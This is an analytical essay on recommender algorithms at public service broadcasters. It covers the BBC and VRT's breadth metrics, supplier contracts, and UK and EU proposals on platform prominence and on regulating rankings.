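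The BBC's strategy has since become more ambitious. In March 2024 the BBC promised algorithms built around impartiality, breadth and depth, which would introduce people to types of content they don't already use. Interviews from the same spring suggest that growth was still its top priority.

### Growth and breadth at the BBC and VRT

Those interviews come from *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), which compares the BBC with the Flemish broadcaster VRT. The study draws on interviews with 16 managers and specialists and on both organisations' policy documents.

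| | BBC iPlayer | VRT MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Outside rules specifically about algorithms | None | A contract with the Flemish government requires a recommender that broadens tastes |
| Main aim | Growth in use, then breadth | Personalisation and breadth together |
| Editors' influence | They help design business rules, order the rows and fill much of the home page | They pick the most prominent items, decide where algorithms appear and define content categories |
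| Score for breadth | None reported | A "taste score" from 0 to 100 |

The BBC's chief product officer argued that the algorithm should first find what people like, so that they see the value of the BBC, and only then show them how much else there is. This order is reasonable, and it serves universality by bringing more people in, but someone must decide when the second stage begins. If it begins only after a person has visited in, say, ten separate weeks, someone who visits twice a year may never reach it. If nobody sets a threshold, the second stage may never begin for anyone.

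VRT's contract for 2021 to 2025 didn't leave breadth for later. The broadcaster sorts programmes into six categories. A viewer who watches only one category has a taste score of 0, and one who divides their viewing evenly among all six scores 100. A formula with this property is:

score = 100 × (−sum of *p* log₂ *p* over the categories) ÷ log₂ 6

where *p* is each category's share of the person's viewing. VRT's own formula may differ. With this one, a viewer who watches only drama scores 0, and replacing one drama in ten with a documentary raises the score to 18.

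Flanders' media regulator assessed the scheme favourably, noting that the score doubled between September and December 2022 among people who had started with a low one. This is limited evidence that the taste-broadening algorithm worked, because people selected for unusually low scores tend to score higher later even if nothing changes. A new user who has watched only one programme must score 0, so their score can only rise. The regulator also credited some of the rise to editors' manual choices. A control group would have shown how much of the rise was due to the algorithm.

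The score also treats all categories as equally valuable. One VRT director told Iordache and colleagues that a programme about how sport builds communities counted the same as a football match, and wanted the system to favour the programme about communities. The manager of VRT MAX had noticed that the data team seldom talked about the taste-broadening algorithm any more: "it's in place, it's doing its job". Another manager wasn't sure which performance indicator the organisation was really looking at.

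The contract seems to have kept breadth on VRT's agenda. At the BBC, editors worried more about compliance, meaning impartiality, harm and reputation. Both organisations are well funded, but they differ in size, market and history, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference the contract caused.

### A synagogue and a memorial day

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the Dutch broadcaster NOS, *Der Spiegel* and Schibsted. The study does not match interviewees with their employers. Seven of the nine organisations personalised some part of their service. One had recently dropped personalised recommendations after six months because they went against its ethos.

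One data scientist described how a recommender that compares the content of articles immediately linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The scientist didn't want to connect everything about Jewish people with the Holocaust, and editors warned that the link might be inappropriate.

Nothing was wrong with either article. The software was designed to find articles with similar content, and it couldn't tell a relevant connection from a crude one. A list of sensitive items like the BBC's could easily miss this kind of mistake, because the problem is how the articles are paired. A site with 1,000 articles has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for editors to read. But if they picked 100 sensitive articles and looked only at the top five recommendations under each, they could check all 500 pairs in less than an hour and a half, at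 ten seconds per pair.

Writing a rule afterwards is harder. A ban on linking those two articles would not prevent a similar pairing after the next attack on a mosque. A rule allowing reports of attacks on a religious group to link only to other reports of the same event would prevent most bad pairings, but it would also block links to a good explainer on the history of antisemitism. An organisation might accept this for automatic links and let editors add the explainer by hand.

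Different teams can also write separate rules for the same policy. One interviewee's organisation removes political programmes from rows headed "if you liked" to avoid seeming to promote a political persuasion. Another of its recommenders may have a very similar rule, written differently by another team. If editors change the policy, somebody has to find both rules. The BBC's decision logs would help, provided all teams use the same log.

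When asked about their difficulties, most interviewees, including at least one at each of the nine organisations, named data and infrastructure. One team had four people and no specialist. No interviewee said their organisation used explainability algorithms, such as those that estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a recommendation. Many checked a few users' lists by hand. Three organisations had dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing, and one data scientist found such tools very helpful for spotting inappropriate pairings. Kareem and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, so the nine organisations may be more interested in research than most.

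### Explaining the system in public

In 2023, BBC staff wrote that they could not yet show users how the software had computed their recommendations. That same year, ZDF published explanations of its algorithms for a general audience, along with its public value metrics, and invited feedback. VRT had tried explanatory labels on some recommendations in 2021, and later expanded the description of its algorithm in its privacy policy.

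Several engineers doubted that audiences want any of this. At one organisation, only one person, a student interested in the subject, got in touch during the recommender's first year. Another interviewee feared that explaining every recommendation would overload people with information. A third resisted giving readers full control because the newsroom would then find it harder to push a story it considers important.

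Low demand from viewers is a good reason not to put a paragraph under every programme, but it does not justify publishing nothing, because the main readers of a page like ZDF's are probably regulators, researchers and journalists. Without such a page, they have to infer a service's goals from test accounts. ZDF's metrics let them ask why coverage fell or popularity rose. But averages can hide differences between groups, and the broadcaster chooses what to publish, so disclosure makes an independent audit easier but does not replace it.

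### What a supplier's contract should secure

Many organisations have too few engineers to build a recommender. One organisation in the study by Kareem and colleagues had outsourced its system, an "out of the box solution" that matches articles by content and then applies business rules. Its staff had developed the rules with editors, so the organisation kept its editorial influence. The interviewee found the system hard to debug, but blamed the data infrastructure rather than the supplier. The Ada Lovelace Institute documented that BBC Sounds also used an outside supplier's recommender before the BBC replaced it with its own.

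Few supplier contracts are public, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when they go wrong, but cases from other kinds of systems show what a buyer would miss.

| What the contract should secure | A case that shows why |
|---|---|
| The objective, each weight in it, and the right to change them | "Optimised for engagement" would not have told a buyer how heavily X's ranking favours replies over likes. |
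| Logs of the candidates as well as the final lists | Outsiders can't say why lifestyle articles were so common among the candidates in Microsoft's news dataset. |
| An archive of complete pages, including editors' rows | Researchers who studied a German video service had to rely on the Internet Archive's incomplete copies. |
| The exact definition of every metric | The diversity scores from ARD's live test can be read in two opposite ways. |
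| Test results for every version, broken down by subject | The most accurate entries in Ekstra Bladet's contest recommended very different amounts of news. |
| Dated notice of every change to the model | Auditors who repeated earlier tests of TikTok could not be sure how far TikTok itself had changed. |

The contract should define "weights", because the word can mean two things. The weights in the objective set how much a click counts compared with a minute of viewing, and an editor can discuss them. The weights inside a trained model are often millions of numbers that mean nothing on their own. A copy of these is useful mainly if the broadcaster can also run the model on its own catalogue, change one setting and compare the resulting recommendations.

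A buyer should also be able to write its own business rules, run its own A/B tests, switch the recommender off without the supplier's help, and take its logs, labels and rules with it when the contract ends. Without the logs, a new system would start with no record of what anyone has watched, and the cold-start problem would apply to the whole audience at once, which makes it hard to leave a bad supplier.

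Payment terms can also work against the mission. A supplier that earns a fee per click loses money each time the broadcaster gives public value more weight. A fixed fee avoids this. The broadcaster is still responsible for the result. The BBC's duty to make news easy to discover, for instance, applies no matter who built the ranking system.

Building a recommender in-house avoids these problems but does not by itself ensure that it serves editorial values. In 2023 the BBC owned every part of its recommenders and still judged them by clicks. A small newsroom with a good supplier contract and one editor who reads the logs may have more effective control than a large newsroom whose developers work without editors.

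### On someone else's platform

On an outside platform, the broadcaster's contract consists mostly of terms it didn't write. The broadcaster keeps partial control of two of the four stages between a catalogue and a screen. It decides which of its videos enter the platform's pool, and it usually supplies the title and picture for display. The platform does the scoring and re-ranking.

A broadcaster can publish a balanced selection on an outside platform and still reach people with a lopsided one. Suppose it posts 100 clips in a month, 30 about public affairs and 70 from entertainment shows. The platform's ranking gives the public affairs clips an average of 2,000 views each and the entertainment clips 20,000. Public affairs then makes up 30% of the clips but only about 4% of the views (60,000 of 1,460,000). An annual report that counts uploads would not show this, so the broadcaster should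 count views, and watching time where the platform supplies it.

The team then has to decide how far to adapt its public affairs clips to the platform. Clearer titles and shorter versions might help with little downside. Angrier clips might help more, but making them would mean accepting the platform's values to get its traffic. A team can protect itself by writing down in advance which changes it won't make, and by not using a clip's views as the main reason to commission the next programme.

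Larger broadcasters can also negotiate with platforms. In January 2026 the BBC and YouTube announced an agreement for the BBC to make entertainment, news and children's programmes specifically for the site. YouTube (2026) presents this agreement and its partnerships with ITV and Channel 4 as proof that broadcasters and platforms are natural allies. But Matt Brittin, who became the BBC's director general in 2026 after 18 years at Google, told a UK Parliament committee that a few very powerful technology companies threaten the BBC's ability to distribute what it makes.

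### Britain's prominence proposal

Prominence rules require a service to make certain material easy to find. British law has long given the public service channels the first places in the television programme guide. The Media Act 2024 extends prominence rules to apps such as iPlayer on smart TVs and streaming sticks, though that part is still coming into force. The Act does not cover the feed inside YouTube, the most-watched video service among British children aged 4 to 15.

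On 23 June 2026, the UK government published *Watch this space*, a consultation paper whose proposals would go further. It explores a law that would make social media give prominence to news from public service broadcasters and perhaps from national and local newspapers. The law would also cover video-sharing platforms, according to the government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*. For other public service programmes, the government strongly prefers voluntary agreements and would consider a law only if they fall short.

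Press coverage sometimes makes the plan for news sound narrower than it is. *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026) describes rules for major news events and emergencies, but the consultation paper says prominence matters "especially during times of social unrest or crisis", which doesn't limit it to those times.

No such duty exists yet. The consultation closed on 31 August, and techUK's *DCMS published its long-awaited Media Green Paper* (2026) notes that ministers left many major decisions to a later White Paper, with no timetable. The proposals have so little detail at this stage that lawyers disagree about them less than one might expect. CMS's *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* calls the Green Paper premature in some ways, since the Media Act is not fully in force, and overdue in others.

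YouTube strongly objects to the rule, arguing in a statement in Streaming Media's *YouTube praises UK creativity; pushes back on forced prominence* that it would unfairly move attention away from independent creators, disregard personal taste and make viewers go through content they may not want. The company adds that this could damage trust in the broadcasters. Ravindran's *YouTube Says Somebody Has to Lose. Britain Is Fighting Back* reports a warning from Pedro Pina, YouTube's head in Europe, that every slot reserved for a public broadcaster is one the algorithm can't fill.

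Pina's point is correct, but it applies to every ranking, including YouTube's own, which already takes places from some creators to give them to others. A rule should therefore be judged by how much attention it would take from creators. Suppose a feed has 20 places and attention falls in proportion to 1 ÷ position. A reserved place at the top would get 28% of the attention. One at the bottom would get 1.4%, which would take little from creators but also achieve little. Creators would lose less if the feed would have put a public broadcaster in the reserved place anyway, and much less if the rule covered only searches and pages about news.

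The objection about taste is stronger for comedy than for news. One of the government's aims is a common supply of reliable news, so giving people some of the same reports is intentional. The London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists takes this view in The Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters* (2026), arguing that without guaranteed prominence on YouTube, Britain may lose regulated, trustworthy media altogether, especially if the government switches off broadcast television and leaves viewers reliant on the platforms.

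The government's paper reports that people who use public service news are better informed, less polarised and more trusting of institutions, but they may have chosen public service news because they were already like that. Experiments with test news apps give much stronger grounds for expecting prominence to increase reading than for expecting it to change attitudes.

### Regulating the ranking instead

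Other critics would rather regulate the algorithm itself. If a law reserves one place in 20 for the BBC, the platform still fills the other 19 by engagement. One trusted report may not help much among the angry political posts that such a ranking can favour. A prominence rule also favours established organisations over a new local news site, unless lawmakers find a fair way to include it.

The case for a prominence rule is that anyone can check compliance by counting. A law about what an algorithm should optimise is much harder to enforce, and it gives the state influence over the whole feed rather than one part of it. In *Platforms Will Push Back*, Taylor (2026) asks whether even the simpler prominence rule is workable. A government could pursue both approaches, though one with limited time may have to choose which to attempt first.

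EU law has mostly taken the second approach, in a mild form. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms of use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. They must also assess and reduce risks to public debate and media pluralism. The version without profiling may still rank by popularity, so people who switch to it won't necessarily see more public-affairs content.

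The European Media Freedom Act normally requires a very large platform to give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before it suspends a media organisation's content or reduces its visibility for breaking the platform's terms. This helps against wrongful removal, but it does not entitle a broadcaster to a place in the feed or provide a remedy if the ordinary ranking gives its work little visibility. EU rules on audiovisual services separately allow member states to require prominence for services of general interest. None of these laws binds platforms in Britain, which has left the EU.

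In 2025, Laurens Naudts, Natali Helberger and colleagues proposed a stronger right, to "constructive optimisation". Existing rights let people know something about a recommender or turn part of it off. The proposed right concerns the recommender's purpose, and would entitle people to systems that actively serve individual and public interests, as well as to protection from harmful ones. They look to the Digital Services Act as a way to advance it.

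The right is attractive to public service media because it would address what a recommender optimises for, which prominence rules leave unchanged. But it is hard to decide what counts as constructive. A liberal reading might require better tools for users to say what they want, while a deliberative reading might require calmer and more varied political posts whether or not users ask for them. A regulator would have to pick one reading or accept both, and a platform could defend almost any ranking under the loosest reading. Defining the term for a platform is also politically riskier than for a public broadcaster, because the decision would affect the speech of millions of people. For now the right is only a proposal, and no court or regulator recognises it.

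### A public service algorithm for other people's videos

A broadcaster that can't control the platforms could try to build an alternative. At the Edinburgh TV Festival in August 2026, the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, proposed a public service algorithm and suggested opening the BBC to user-made material (Satellifacts, 2026). UnHerd (2026) describes the idea as a British counterpart to YouTube, an "open platform for creativity" and local news under the BBC's editorial control. A month later, Brittin told another industry conference that the BBC must be an "antidote to the algorithm" (Pennington, 2026).

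The phrase "public service algorithm" is older than the plan. Tony Hall, then director general, was already using it in 2019, when the task was to recommend the BBC's own output in a way that widened people's horizons. Brittin's version would also recommend work by people the BBC doesn't employ, which is a much bigger change than it may seem.

Timandra Harkness, who presents programmes on BBC Radio 4, makes several objections in UnHerd. She argues that hosting amateur videos is unlikely to win back people who think the BBC sidelines their views, since somebody at the BBC will still have selected the videos. The platform could also become a cheap way to replace professional journalists with unpaid contributors, and footage is harder to verify when it comes from people with little legal liability. She grants that a British alternative to Silicon Valley might win political support, and that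 the BBC should arguably involve audiences more in what it offers.

Her first objection is probably right about the BBC's firmest critics, but a platform could succeed without them if it gave local creators an audience they can't get elsewhere. It is uncertain whether it could do that, because creators go where viewers are, and YouTube has far more of both. The second objection depends on budgets that the BBC has not published.

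The third is the most serious for the recommender, because the BBC's catalogue would no longer be closed. If outsiders uploaded 1,000 videos a day and each took ten minutes to check, the BBC would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If it checked fewer videos, the ranking would have to keep out fabrication and abuse as well as serve the mission. The ranking software can already treat a crude connection as a relevant one. Admitting only invited creators would keep the numbers manageable but would be less open.

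UnHerd does not say what the new algorithm would reward, which would matter more than the name. A BBC feed of local videos ranked by clicks would have much the same incentives as the services it is meant to replace. The plan is still under discussion. Corrigan (2026), in *Start the transition early, set a date that doesn't slip back*, reported on 1 December that MPs had questioned Brittin about opening iPlayer to local creators.
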